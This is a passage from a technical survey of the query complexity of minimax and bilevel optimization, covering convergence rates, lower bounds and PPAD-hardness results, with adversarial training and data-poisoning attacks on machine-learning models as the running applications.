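G is a bound on the follower's initial gradient, and the last term is zero if G is below ε√κ. The third term is the number of queries needed to estimate ∇Φ accurately at the final point. It exceeds the second term when κ is larger than LΔ/ε², which can happen when the leader starts close to a solution. The follower's starting error adds only a logarithm, but if G is unbounded, no finite number of queries is enough for every game. An AI research system called Colombo, powered by GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out nearly all of the research for this paper and audited it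 with the help of the proof checker Lean.

Some methods reduce the noise in their gradient estimates by reusing examples. After a short step, they compute how the gradient has changed on the same random examples and add that change to their old estimate. This works under averaged smoothness, meaning that gradient estimates computed at two points from the same sample differ in root mean square by at most a constant times the distance between the points. Zhang, Wu and Yang prove that the best possible rate under this assumption is the smaller of κ^(3/2)/ε³ and κ/ε⁴. Reusing examples therefore improves the rate only if κ is below about 1/ε².

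For optimization stationarity, a merely concave follower's problem is as hard as a strongly concave one with κ of order 1/ε². Substituting this κ into either κ/ε⁴ or κ^(3/2)/ε³ gives 1/ε⁶. Wu, Gu and Yang prove the 1/ε⁶ lower bound for ordinary noisy gradients. Song and Xu (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction*, show that it still holds under averaged smoothness, even if a method can evaluate each random sample at any number of points. Reusing examples therefore does not improve the rate here, although it improves the one-player rate from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³.

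### Comparing the rates

The table shows how the number of gradient evaluations grows with κ and 1/ε, omitting logarithms and all other constants. A dash means the results above include no separate bound for gradient descent ascent. The last column evaluates the best upper bound at κ = 100 and ε = 0.01 with every constant set to 1.

| Follower and gradients | Stationarity measure | Gradient descent ascent | Best upper bound | Lower bound | Example |
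|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave, exact | Gradient of Φ | κ²/ε² | √κ/ε² | √κ/ε² | 10⁵ |
| Strongly concave, exact | Optimization or game | – | √κ/ε² | √κ/ε² | 10⁵ |
| Strongly concave, noisy | Gradient of Φ | κ³/ε⁴ | κ/ε⁴ | κ/ε⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
| Strongly concave, noisy | Optimization | – | κ/ε⁴ | κ/ε⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
| Strongly concave, noisy with averaged smoothness, κ below 1/ε² | Optimization | – | κ^(3/2)/ε³ | κ^(3/2)/ε³ | 10⁹ |
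| Merely concave, exact | Optimization | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ | 10⁶ |
| Merely concave, exact | Game | – | 1/ε^(5/2) | 1/ε^(5/2) | 10⁵ |
| Merely concave, noisy, with or without averaged smoothness | Optimization | 1/ε⁸ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² |

Minimising one function to this accuracy takes about 10⁴ exact gradients. When the follower's problem is strongly concave with κ = 100, the best methods need 10⁵ and gradient descent ascent needs 10⁸. At a thousand gradients per second, that takes 100 seconds and 28 hours respectively. With noisy gradients, the best methods need 10¹⁰, which takes about 116 days at the same speed, and the bound for gradient descent ascent is 10¹⁴.

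Strong concavity is not always worth exploiting. If κ were a million and ε were 0.01, √κ/ε² would be 10⁷, while the 1/ε³ bound for merely concave followers would be 10⁶. That bound also applies to a strongly concave follower with a bounded set of choices, so the leader could get a smaller bound by ignoring the strong concavity.

### Why the counts do not predict running time

Setting the constants to 1 hides large differences. If L is 50 and Δ is 10, the main term for a strongly concave follower with exact gradients is 500 times larger than when both are 1. The rates also ignore the fixed factors in the proofs, which can differ a lot between a simple method and one with nested loops.

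Exact and noisy gradients also differ in how much computation they take. An exact gradient on CIFAR-10 requires a pass over all 50,000 training images, so 10⁵ exact gradients take 5 × 10⁹ single-image gradients. This is half of the 10¹⁰ in the noisy case, although the counts in the table differ by a factor of 100,000.

A finite training set also allows faster methods than either of these. Zhou proves that, for n examples under averaged smoothness, the best possible number of single-example gradients is

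n + min(√n κ, n^(3/4)√κ) · LΔ/ε²,

up to logarithms, if the follower starts at its best response. For 50,000 images, this comes to about 2 × 10⁸ with the same κ, ε and constants. The method behind this count combines proximal steps with the reuse of examples.

A lower bound only shows that some function in the class is hard. For the bound of 10⁵ in the first row, that function is a chain with on the order of 10,000 leader coordinates and about ten follower coordinates between each pair. A trained model's loss need not resemble this, so the bound does not rule out an attacker finding a damaging response to a particular model much sooner. The bound also may not apply, because all of these rates assume a smooth objective, and Shi and Luo (2026) point out in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that objectives in real applications usually have kinks.

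Better worst-case rates do not always mean faster training. Lin and colleagues trained image classifiers against penalised perturbations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. They compared gradient descent ascent with a nested method that took 20 ascent steps before each leader step. Gradient descent ascent reached higher test accuracy in the same running time on all three data sets. It used a follower step size just 20 times the leader's, a ratio that matches κ² only if κ is between 4 and 5.

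## What does it cost when attacker and learner have different objectives?

If the leader's goal is not the exact opposite of the follower's, the leader has to estimate the hypergradient, which contains the inverse of a Hessian. When the follower's problem is strongly convex and all gradients are exact, the number of gradients needed still grows as 1/ε², as in a minimax game, but it grows much faster with the condition number κ. The best minimax methods need about √κ/ε² gradients, while any deterministic method for general-sum games needs at least about κ^(5/2)/ε² in the worst case. With noisy gradients, the number grows as 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε⁴ in a minimax game.

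### Three ways to estimate the hypergradient

Chen, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Near-Optimal Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles*, describe the main approaches.

Implicit differentiation follows the hypergradient formula directly, as total gradient descent ascent does. For each leader step, the algorithm trains the follower's model almost to its optimum and then solves a linear system using Hessian-vector products. With fast solvers, each of these two stages takes about √κ iterations, times a logarithmic factor. When κ is 100, each leader step needs a few dozen gradients and a few dozen Hessian-vector products, and each product takes more computation than a gradient.

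A second approach is to train the follower for K steps and differentiate through the whole training run. Automatic differentiation software works backwards through the steps, computing a Hessian-vector product for each. It normally has to store every intermediate model, which means a billion numbers for a model with a million parameters and 1,000 training steps. A shorter run needs less memory but, as in the averaging example, underestimates the follower's response.

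Penalty methods avoid second derivatives altogether. The leader minimises

F(x, y) + λ(G(x, y) − min over y′ of G(x, y′)),

where λ is a large number and the bracket measures how far y is from being a best response. The algorithm trains two models for each leader step. One is the ordinary best response y\*, and the other, y_λ, minimises F + λG, so it is shifted slightly in the leader's favour. The estimate of the hypergradient is then

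F_x(x, y_λ) + λ(G_x(x, y_λ) − G_x(x, y\*)).

In the averaging example, the attacker wants to minimise −w². At a = 5 the learner's best response is w = 0.5, and with λ = 100 the shifted model is about 0.50505. The gradient G_a changes by −0.00101 from the best response to the shifted model. Multiplying this change by λ gives −0.101, close to the exact hypergradient of −0.1.

The error of this estimate is of order κ³/λ, so λ has to grow as 1/ε, which makes the penalised objective very steep. Chen, Ma and Zhang showed that it is steep only in y. Once y has been optimised, the curvature in x is of order κ³ however large λ is. The leader can therefore take much longer steps than the follower, and the total number of gradients falls to order 1/ε², up to logarithms. This disproved a conjecture by Kwon and colleagues that methods without second derivatives are inherently slower. Their earlier analysis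 had needed 1/ε³ gradients because the steepness seemed to require tiny steps.

### Why κ matters more than in a minimax game

Chen, Ji and Zhang (2025), in *On the Condition Number Dependency in Bilevel Optimization*, use a simple follower that shows where the extra cost comes from:

G(x, y) = (μ/2)‖y‖² − L x·y.

The follower's best response is y\* = κx, so when the leader moves, the follower moves κ times as far. If the leader's loss F depends only on y, the value function is Φ(x) = F(κx), which has κ times the slope of F and κ² times its curvature. To bring the slope of Φ below ε, the leader has to bring the slope of F below ε/κ. Substituting ε/κ for ε in the one-player benchmark gives κ²/ε².

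In the minimax game f(x, y) = L x·y − (μ/2)‖y‖², the best response is again κx, but the value function is (κL/2)‖x‖². Its curvature is κL instead of κ²L because the follower's reaction has no first-order effect on the leader's loss.

The rest of the lower bound comes from the time needed to compute the follower's response. As in the minimax proofs, Chen, Ji and Zhang place a path of about √κ follower coordinates between neighbouring leader coordinates. The leader's chain can have on the order of κ²LΔ/ε² links, which gives a total lower bound on the order of κ^(5/2)LΔ/ε².

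The bound depends on how strongly one end of the path responds to a change at the other. With the matrix used in earlier minimax proofs, the response grows only as √κ, and the bound is κ^(3/2)/ε². Ji (2026) proved this weaker bound in *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles*. The later construction changes the matrix near the ends of the path so that the response grows as κ.

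The κ^(5/2) bound also covers deterministic methods that use Hessian-vector products. The followers in the hard examples are quadratic, so a Hessian-vector product is exactly the difference between two gradients and adds no information. For randomised methods, *An Ω(κ_y^8ε^{-6}) Lower Bound for Stochastic NC-SC Bilevel Optimization with First-order Oracles* (Gu, Wu and Yang, 2026) proves a slightly weaker bound of κ²/ε².

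When the follower's objective is quadratic, existing methods match the κ^(5/2) lower bound up to logarithms. For other strongly convex objectives, the best known upper bound is κ^(7/2)/ε², and nobody has closed the gap between the two bounds. The follower's Hessian can vary from point to point in this case, so the value function's curvature can reach κ³, and the leader needs about κ³/ε² steps with about √κ follower gradients in each. The upper bound also uses a larger version of κ, whose numerator includes how fast the follower's Hessian changes and how steep F is.

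### Why noise does more damage

A minimax leader can estimate its gradient by averaging noisy samples. If each sample has a standard deviation of 1, averaging about 10,000 of them reduces it to 0.01. When the objectives differ, the leader needs the hypergradient, which also depends on how the follower's gradient changes between points. A method that uses only gradients has to subtract two of them and divide by the distance between the points, which magnifies the noise. If the points are 0.02 apart, the result has a standard deviation of about 71, and reducing that to 0.01 takes about 50 million pairs. The penalty method also magnifies the noise, because it multiplies a difference of gradients by λ.

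Moving the points further apart reduces the noise but makes the difference a worse approximation to the derivative. Pan and Yang (2026) work out the best compromise in *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles*. Suppose the follower's gradients have p derivatives in y and the pth is Lipschitz. Combining gradients at several points a distance τ apart can reduce the approximation error to order τᵖ, while the variance grows as 1/τ². Keeping the error below ε requires τ to be about ε^(1/p). Each leader step then takes about 1/ε^(2 + 2/p) queries, and there are about 1/ε² steps, so the total is about 1/ε^(4 + 2/p).

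Pan and Yang prove that this is the best possible power of 1/ε for every fixed p. The usual assumptions correspond to p = 1, which gives a rate of 1/ε⁶. Ignoring κ and other constants, reaching ε = 0.01 takes 10¹² queries when p = 1, 10¹⁰ when p = 2 and 10⁹ when p = 4. As the follower gets smoother, the rate approaches 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸ queries.

Extra smoothness helps less when gradients are exact. If the follower is quadratic and the leader's loss has a Lipschitz Hessian, the best rate improves from κ^(5/2)/ε² to κ^(9/4)/ε^(7/4), up to logarithms. This is a tenfold improvement at κ = 100 and ε = 0.01.

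For p = 1, Gu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of κ⁸/ε⁶ queries for every method that uses noisy gradients, including adaptive and randomised ones. Their chain has on the order of κ²/ε² links, and a method needs about κ⁶/ε⁴ queries to find each new one. Information about the next link is scaled by 1/κ in the follower's gradient, so it is faint in the gradients a method observes. The inverse Hessian multiplies it by κ, so it still has its full effect on the hypergradient.

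If each query also returns unbiased estimates of Hessian-vector products with bounded variance, the method doesn't have to approximate these products by subtracting gradients, and the power of 1/ε goes back to 4. Chen, Ji and Zhang prove a lower bound of κ⁴/ε⁴ in this case, and the best method they cite uses about κ⁹/ε⁴ gradients.

A poisoning attacker who knows the training data and the learner's code can usually compute these products. The attacker can also compute gradients on the same random batch at two nearby points and subtract them, which cancels most of the noise. The 1/ε⁶ bound assumes fresh noise at every query, so it does not apply to methods that reuse batches this way. It also does not apply when only the leader's gradients are noisy, in which case the penalty method needs about 1/ε⁴ gradients.

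### The costs at κ = 100 and ε = 0.01

The table omits logarithms, sets all other constants to 1 and treats the two versions of κ as equal.

| Information available | Minimax game | General-sum lower bound | General-sum upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, quadratic follower | √κ/ε² (10⁵) | κ^(5/2)/ε² (10⁹) | κ^(5/2)/ε² (10⁹) |
| Exact gradients, any strongly convex follower | √κ/ε² (10⁵) | κ^(5/2)/ε² (10⁹) | κ^(7/2)/ε² (10¹¹) |
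| Noisy gradients | κ/ε⁴ (10¹⁰) | κ⁸/ε⁶ (10²⁸) | κ¹¹/ε⁶ (10³⁴) |
| Noisy gradients and Hessian-vector products | – | κ⁴/ε⁴ (10¹⁶) | κ⁹/ε⁴ (10²⁶) |

At a thousand gradients per second, evaluating 10⁹ gradients takes about 12 days, and no computer could evaluate 10²⁸. Like the minimax bounds, these counts describe the worst case, so a learner can't conclude from them that poisoning its model will be slow.

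### When training has many solutions

All of these rates assume that the follower's problem is strongly convex. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (Zeng, Bhatt and Ganesh, 2026) points out that this is reasonable for the final layer of a network if either the features entering it are not redundant or the learner adds a small penalty on squared weights. The theory therefore suits a learner who retrains only the last layer of an existing network. But a small penalty can mean a large κ. With L = 1 and μ = 0.0001, κ is 10,000, and κ^(5/2)/ε² is 10¹⁴ at ε = 0.01.

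A learner who trains the whole network usually has many solutions to choose from, and the value function can then jump. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2023) gives an example in which the leader chooses x to minimize F = x² + y² and the follower chooses y between 0 and 1 to minimize G = xy. If x is positive, the follower picks y = 0 and the leader's loss is x². If x is negative, the follower picks y = 1 and the loss is x² + 1. At x = 0 every y is a best response, and the optimistic convention picks y = 0. The leader's best choice is therefore x = 0, where the loss is 0 but the value function has no derivative. At x = −0.005 the slope has size 0.01, so a method with tolerance ε = 0.01 could stop there with a loss of about 1, even though moving 0.005 to the right would reduce the loss to 0.

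A leader can fail to make progress even when the follower has exactly one best response. Chen, Xu and Zhang construct a follower whose problem is strictly convex but whose curvature can be arbitrarily weak in some directions. The follower's training uncovers the coordinates of a long chain one at a time, and the leader's loss depends only on the later ones. Until training reaches them, the leader observes a gradient of zero, even though the true value function, (x + 1)²/2, has a slope of 1 at the starting point x = 0. For any fixed budget of steps, they can make the chain long enough that a zero-respecting method, which changes a coordinate only after observing a nonzero gradient in it, never leaves x = 0.

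The algorithm recovers a rate of about κ⁴/ε² under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which allows many solutions but makes the solution set move continuously with x. This guarantee holds only if the penalised problem that the algorithm solves also satisfies the condition.

Even when the follower's set of best responses changes smoothly with the leader's choice, the leader's preferred point in that set may not. In an example from *Select-then-differentiate* (2026), the best responses form a circle whose radius depends on the leader's choice. As that choice approaches zero, the preferred point switches between two candidates infinitely often, and each switch creates a kink in the value function. Under a local version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the value function has a gradient wherever the preferred point is unique.

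For a poisoning attacker, the optimistic convention assumes that training will end at the most damaging of the learner's possible models. The model the learner actually gets depends on the initial weights and the order of the examples, so the attacker may learn little about it from a small hypergradient of the optimistic value function. The attacker also cannot easily check whether the assumption holds. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) notes that finding all of a non-convex follower's local minima and then selecting the best one for the leader is impossible in practice.

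Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization*, study a related problem in which the hypergradient is undefined. There is a single variable z, and the aim is to minimise F among the minimisers of G. A learner might use this to choose the most robust of many models that fit the training data equally well. Their test for a stationary point requires ∇G(z) to be small, and ∇F(z) + λ∇G(z) to be small for some λ ≥ 0. At such a point, no small change can noticeably reduce F without increasing G. To bring both norms to at most ε, their method takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps, or 10⁸ at ε = 0.01. Passing the test doesn't ensure that z is near a global minimiser of G.

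### A poisoning attack with a convergence proof

*Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for an attack in which the attacker picks a target model in advance and alters the training data until the learner's model matches it. The paper studies traffic prediction, where physical limits on speeds and signal times constrain the learner's problem. As the data change, a constraint can become active or inactive, and at that point the trained model may not be a differentiable function of the data.

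Wang and colleagues handle kinks in the learner's response with semi-derivatives, which measure the rate of change in one direction at a time. Suppose the attacker chooses x, the learner responds with |x|, and the attacker wants to maximise x + 2|x|. This objective has no gradient at x = 0, but it rises at a rate of 3 moving right and 1 moving left, so the attacker moves right.

They prove that each step multiplies the distance to the target, measured by an objective H, by at most 1 − σ/L. Here σ is the strong-convexity constant of H as a function of the training data, and L bounds H's second derivatives. If L/σ is 100, about 460 steps are enough to reduce the distance by a factor of 100. This is far faster than any rate in the table, because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy.

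The assumptions are very restrictive. Wang and colleagues say that strong convexity holds if the attacker measures distance with a squared norm, but this only makes H strongly convex in the model, not in the data. For example, if an attacker controls two numbers in an average, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the average unchanged. H is flat in that direction, so it can't be strongly convex in the data. The bound on second derivatives is also a problem because it rules out kinks in H, which are the reason for using semi-derivatives.

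The experiment doesn't meet the assumptions either. The victim is a support vector machine that uses highway data to predict whether a vehicle will change lanes. The attack tries to make it give equal weight to a vehicle's sideways speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Small changes to examples well outside the classifier's margin don't change the trained model, so H is again flat in some directions. The attack reached its target after slightly altering four data points, while a gradient-based attack stalled after a few steps. This is evidence that semi-derivatives work well in practice, but not that the proved rate applies. The attacker also had full knowledge of the model and its data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may violate their assumption of a unique trained model.

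### Several learners trained on the same data

One poisoned data set may reach many learners, which makes the attacker a leader with several followers. Niu and colleagues extend the penalty approach to this case. Their method takes on the order of k²/ε^(6+α) gradient evaluations for k followers and any α > 0. With ten followers, ε = 0.01 and α near zero, that is slightly more than 10¹⁴ evaluations if the other constants are 1.

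The theorem requires the followers' game to be strongly monotone, which guarantees a single, stable equilibrium among them. It also requires each follower's loss to be strongly convex jointly in the leader's choice and its own. Linear regression with a penalty on squared weights meets this second condition if the attacker changes only the answers attached to the training examples, but not if the attacker changes the inputs. The loss on a poisoned input z with answer 1 is (1 − wz)², which falls as w and z both increase from zero. A penalty on w does not restore convexity, because z can grow much faster than w.

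When learners train separately, no learner's loss depends on another's model, so an attacker can add the losses and treat all the learners as one follower with a longer list of parameters. If each loss is strongly convex, so is the sum, and the single-follower rate of 1/ε² applies. The theorem's slower rate matters only when the learners' choices affect one another, as they might if competing firms train pricing models on the same poisoned market data.

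## What happens when neither player's problem has convex structure?

If the leader's problem isn't convex and the follower's isn't concave, no method can find a game-stationary pair efficiently for every smooth function. Most of the proofs date from 2026. These are worst-case results, and rates similar to those for concave followers are still possible under extra assumptions about the follower.

### Gradient steps that never settle

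Suppose f(x, y) = xy, with both variables between −1 and 1, and the players take gradient steps of size 1 at the same time. From (1, 1), they move to (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1), (1, −1), (1, 0) and back to (1, 1). They repeat these eight positions and never reach the origin, the only stationary pair.

A single player using gradient descent can't cycle like this, because each sufficiently small step lowers the function, so the player never returns to an earlier point. In the game, one player lowers f while the other raises it, and here its value repeats the sequence 1, 0, −1, 0.

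Extragradient steps solve this game, which is linear in each variable. They fail on

f(x, y) = xy − x²/4 + x⁴/8 + y²/4 − y⁴/8,

which near the origin is neither convex in x nor concave in y. The origin is again the only stationary pair. If the players take very small steps, the squared distance r² from the origin changes at a rate of r² − (x⁴ + y⁴). Since x⁴ + y⁴ lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴, the distance grows whenever it is below 1 and shrinks whenever it is above √2. Play ends up circling between those two distances. Extragradient steps of any size also move away from the origin once play is close to it.

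In a small game, a computer could still find this stationary pair by checking a grid of points, but larger games need a better method. With ten values for each of 100 variables, the grid would have 10¹⁰⁰ points.

### A solution that exists but may be hard to find

When each player chooses from a box, a game-stationary pair always exists. A step of projected gradient descent ascent maps the product of the two boxes continuously to itself, so it has at least one fixed point by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. That point is game-stationary, but the theorem gives no efficient way to find it.

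Computer scientists study problems of this kind through a class called PPAD. Its defining problem starts with 2ⁿ points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. Given the start of one line, the task is to find the end of a line or another start. A solution must exist because the given line has to end. Two short programs compute the next and previous points, but when n = 100 the line could have about 10³⁰ points, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

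PPAD contains every problem that translates efficiently into the End-of-the-Line problem. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates efficiently into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves PPAD-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

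PPAD-hardness applies even to an algorithm that is given the full description of f. In the query model, the algorithm gets only f's value and gradient at the points it queries, but it can do unlimited computation between queries. Because the algorithm has less information, researchers can prove lower bounds in this model without unproved assumptions.

### Constraints that tie the players together

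Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that finding an approximately stationary pair is PPAD-complete in games where one player's choice restricts the other's. They also proved that the number of queries needed to find one is exponential in at least one of 1/ε, the number of variables d, and the bounds on f's slope and curvature.

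They explain the contrast with minimisation by looking at long paths of improving moves. In minimisation, f falls along the whole path, so its value at any point is enough to tell how far along the path that point is. In a game the values can repeat, so a long path can be hidden inside f.

A simple function shows why the constraints matter. Let g be any smooth map from the box to itself, and let

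f(x, y) = (g(x) − x)·(y − x).

If a constraint keeps y very close to x, both players' gradients point approximately along g(x) − x, so the players move together and stop only near a point where g(x) = x. Finding such a point is PPAD-hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) gives a simpler proof and shows that the problem is hard even when f is bilinear.

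But this f is linear in y, so the follower's problem is concave. If the players had separate constraints, the methods for concave followers would find a game-stationary pair in about 1/ε^(5/2) gradient evaluations. The hardness therefore comes from constraints that link the two players' choices, which standard evasion models don't have.

### Logic gates inside a smooth function

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is PPAD-hard even when neither player's choice restricts the other's. The result holds even if each player chooses d numbers between 0 and 1, and 1/ε and the bounds on f grow only polynomially with d. If PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, no method can solve this problem for all such functions in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

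In the hardness result, stationarity is measured by the largest gain that a linear approximation predicts from any permitted move, which is what FOSC measures for an attack. A pair with a normal-cone residual of ε has a predicted gain of at most ε√d, so finding pairs with small residuals is hard too.

The proof turns a logic circuit into a smooth function. The circuit contains loops, so it may have no consistent assignment of 0s and 1s. For example, no assignment works for a NOT gate whose output is also its input. Each wire can therefore also carry an undecided value. A NOR gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. A PURIFY gate copies a definite input to two outputs, and at least one output must be definite even if the input is undecided. A valid assignment always exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard.

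Each player has a group of variables for every wire. The wire carries a 1 if the two groups are far apart and a 0 if they are close together. A smooth step function converts the distance into a number between 0 and 1. For a NOR gate, Bernasconi and Castiglioni add the two input numbers and apply a function that equals 1 up to ¼, then falls smoothly to 0 at ½ and stays there. The result, s, is the gate's output.

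Two terms in f put the value s on the output wire. The first is s·H, where H depends on that wire's variables, and the second is a multiple of the squared distance between the two players' groups of variables. When s is 0, only the second term remains. One player then tries to reduce the distance and the other to increase it, and the pair is stationary only when the two groups coincide, so the wire carries a 0. When s is 1, H pushes the groups apart, so the wire carries a 1.

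However, no suitable H can push the players apart everywhere, because Brouwer's theorem guarantees a point where they can stay together. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore choose H so that finding this point is itself PPAD-hard. Any stationary pair then gives a solution either to the circuit or to the problem hidden in H, and both are hard to find.

A wire's variables also affect the gates it feeds into, which gives the players an unwanted incentive to change those variables. The proof makes many copies of each wire's variables and gives each copy a different multiple of the squared distance, some positive and some negative. In some copies, the multiple nearly cancels the incentive.

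### Exponentially many queries

The February result left open whether an algorithm could succeed with few queries and a lot of computation. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni et al., May 2026) ruled this out for the same separate constraints. When ε shrinks polynomially with d, every algorithm needs at least 2 to the power dᶜ queries in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. The bound also applies to algorithms that can query second derivatives, or derivatives of any fixed order.

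The main new ingredient is a gate whose output comes from a hidden table. The algorithm can learn the table only by querying f, and each query reveals at most polynomially many entries. Solving the circuit requires exponentially many entries, and therefore exponentially many queries.

The bound doesn't apply when ε is fixed. For example, an algorithm that made d^(1/ε) queries would be consistent with it. At ε = 0.1 that is d¹⁰ queries, which is polynomial in d but comes to 10³⁰ when d is 1,000.

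### Quadratic functions and games with two variables

In June 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that the problem is PPAD-hard even when f is a quadratic polynomial in which no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. The problem is easy if f is linear.

A product of variables can act as a logic gate. Suppose the leader controls z, between 0 and 1, and f contains the term

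z(u + v − ½).

This term acts as a NOR gate. If u and v are both 0, the bracket is negative and the leader sets z to 1. If either is 1, the bracket is positive and the leader sets z to 0. The leader also controls u and v, so the proof gives the term a small weight to stop it from disturbing them. Combining such gates with H gives a cubic polynomial. The last step replaces the cubic terms with quadratic ones that have nearly the same effect on the players' gradients.

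*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) independently proves hardness for quadratics. It also shows that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when two players compete against a team of two.

Quadratics show the difference between query hardness and computational hardness. An algorithm can learn every coefficient that affects the gradients from 2d + 1 gradient queries, one at the origin and one along each coordinate. Finding a stationary pair from those coefficients still takes a lot of computation unless PPAD-hard problems are easy.

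All of these constructions need many variables. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (October 2026) proved CLS-hardness for games in which each player has only one variable. CLS is a class of problems in PPAD that can also be solved by repeatedly improving a score until no further improvement is possible. The result is weaker than PPAD-hardness, but it still rules out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy, unless every problem in CLS has a polynomial-time algorithm.

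They also proved that any deterministic method needs on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case, which is about 100,000 for ε = 10⁻¹⁰. A single player minimising over one variable can reach the same accuracy in about 35 queries by repeatedly halving an interval according to the sign of the derivative. A grid search still solves the two-player problem in a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε.

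### What do the hardness results rule out?

A gradient method cannot be guaranteed to reach game stationarity in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε for every smooth game, so any proof of a polynomial rate must use some further property of f. Finding the standard kinds of local equilibrium is no easier, because game stationarity is a necessary condition for them, as Bernasconi and colleagues note.

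The results do not show that training a particular network is hard. The hard functions contain circuits designed to defeat algorithms, and the constants used in the proof of the query bound give each player more than 10⁶⁴ variables. Smaller hard functions may exist, but this proof does not construct them.

The difficulty of finding a pair that is stationary for both players at once does not protect a deployed model. Once the learner has fixed w, an evasion attacker maximises a single function, and with exact gradients it can reach a stationary attack in about 1/ε² steps.

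A learner may also not need such a pair. The leader's best choice and the follower's best response to it need not be game-stationary, as in the game 0.2xy − cos y. However, finding the best x directly is also hard, because finding the follower's best response to even a single x is NP-hard in general.

### Followers that cannot get stuck

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which every stationary y is a global maximum, restores a polynomial rate. Gradient ascent can then find the follower's best response, and the value function is smooth. Some non-concave problems satisfy the condition, such as maximising −y² − 3 sin² y.

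In *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity*, Yang, Orvieto and colleagues (2021) proved the κ/ε² rate for Smoothed-AGDA under this condition. With noisy gradients, the method needs about κ²/ε⁴ steps, compared with κ⁴/ε⁴ when the players simply alternate. At κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10¹² steps instead of 10¹⁶.

In *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex–PŁ Minimax Optimization*, Pan and Li (2026) proved the matching lower bound for exact gradients, so the √κ/ε² rate for strongly concave followers does not extend to this class. The same difference appears in one-player problems, where momentum reduces a factor of κ to √κ under strong concavity but not under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. In the game, Pan and Li can place about κ follower coordinates between neighbouring leader coordinates, instead of about √κ.

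This assumption is demanding for an evasion attack, because it requires any attack with a zero gradient to be the strongest one possible. *Universal Gradient Descent Ascent Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (2022) calls the condition too restrictive and argues that it avoids the main difficulty. The Minty condition, another common assumption, requires a solution that the two players' combined steps never lead away from. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (2019) reported that nobody had verified the Minty condition for a practical problem.

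Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, let the follower have stationary points that are not maxima. For some p > L, they define

P(x, y) = f(x, y) + ρ[max over v of (f(x, v) − (p/2)‖v − y‖²) − f(x, y)].

The term in square brackets measures how much the follower could gain from a move, minus a penalty for the move's length, and it is zero exactly when f_y is zero. The algorithm minimises P over both x and y. Since P falls at each step, play cannot cycle.

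If ρ is large enough, nearly stationary points of P are also nearly game-stationary for f, and the method needs about 1/ε² gradients, up to logarithmic factors. One sufficient condition is that f_yy has no zero eigenvalues wherever f_y = 0 and P is small only within a bounded region. This rate is consistent with the hardness results because it omits constants that can be enormous if f_yy has an eigenvalue near zero.

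The drawback for adversarial training is that the stationary pair may contain a very weak attack. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the loss is 0 at a stationary pair, although the follower could raise it to 12.5. The method may even favour weak attacks, because P equals f wherever f_y is zero, so lowering P there means lowering the loss.

### Attackers with a fixed set of algorithms

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, change the model of the attacker instead. A real attacker can't solve a hard maximisation problem exactly, so they assume it runs k known algorithms and uses the best result. If algorithm i returns Aᵢ(x), the learner minimises

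max over i of f(x, Aᵢ(x)).

Choosing the largest of k numbers is the same as choosing weights on them to maximise their weighted average, which is a concave problem. If f and the algorithms are smooth, the earlier theory for concave followers applies.

The learner differentiates through the attacker's whole calculation, so its gradient includes the effect of x on the attack. With randomised attacks, stochastic gradient descent reaches optimization stationarity for the resulting objective in about 1/ε⁴ gradients. With deterministic attacks, a proximal method needs about 1/ε³ gradients, or about 1/ε² times a polynomial in k.

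The constants can be very large. If the attack is T steps of gradient ascent with step size η, its output can change up to (1 + ηL)ᵀ times as fast as x does. With T = 10 and ηL = 1, that factor is 1,024. At ε = 0.01, with the other problem constants set to 1, the bound for stochastic gradient descent rises to about 10²² steps. Fiez and colleagues found in their experiments that gradient norms did not grow exponentially with T, so this bound may be very pessimistic.

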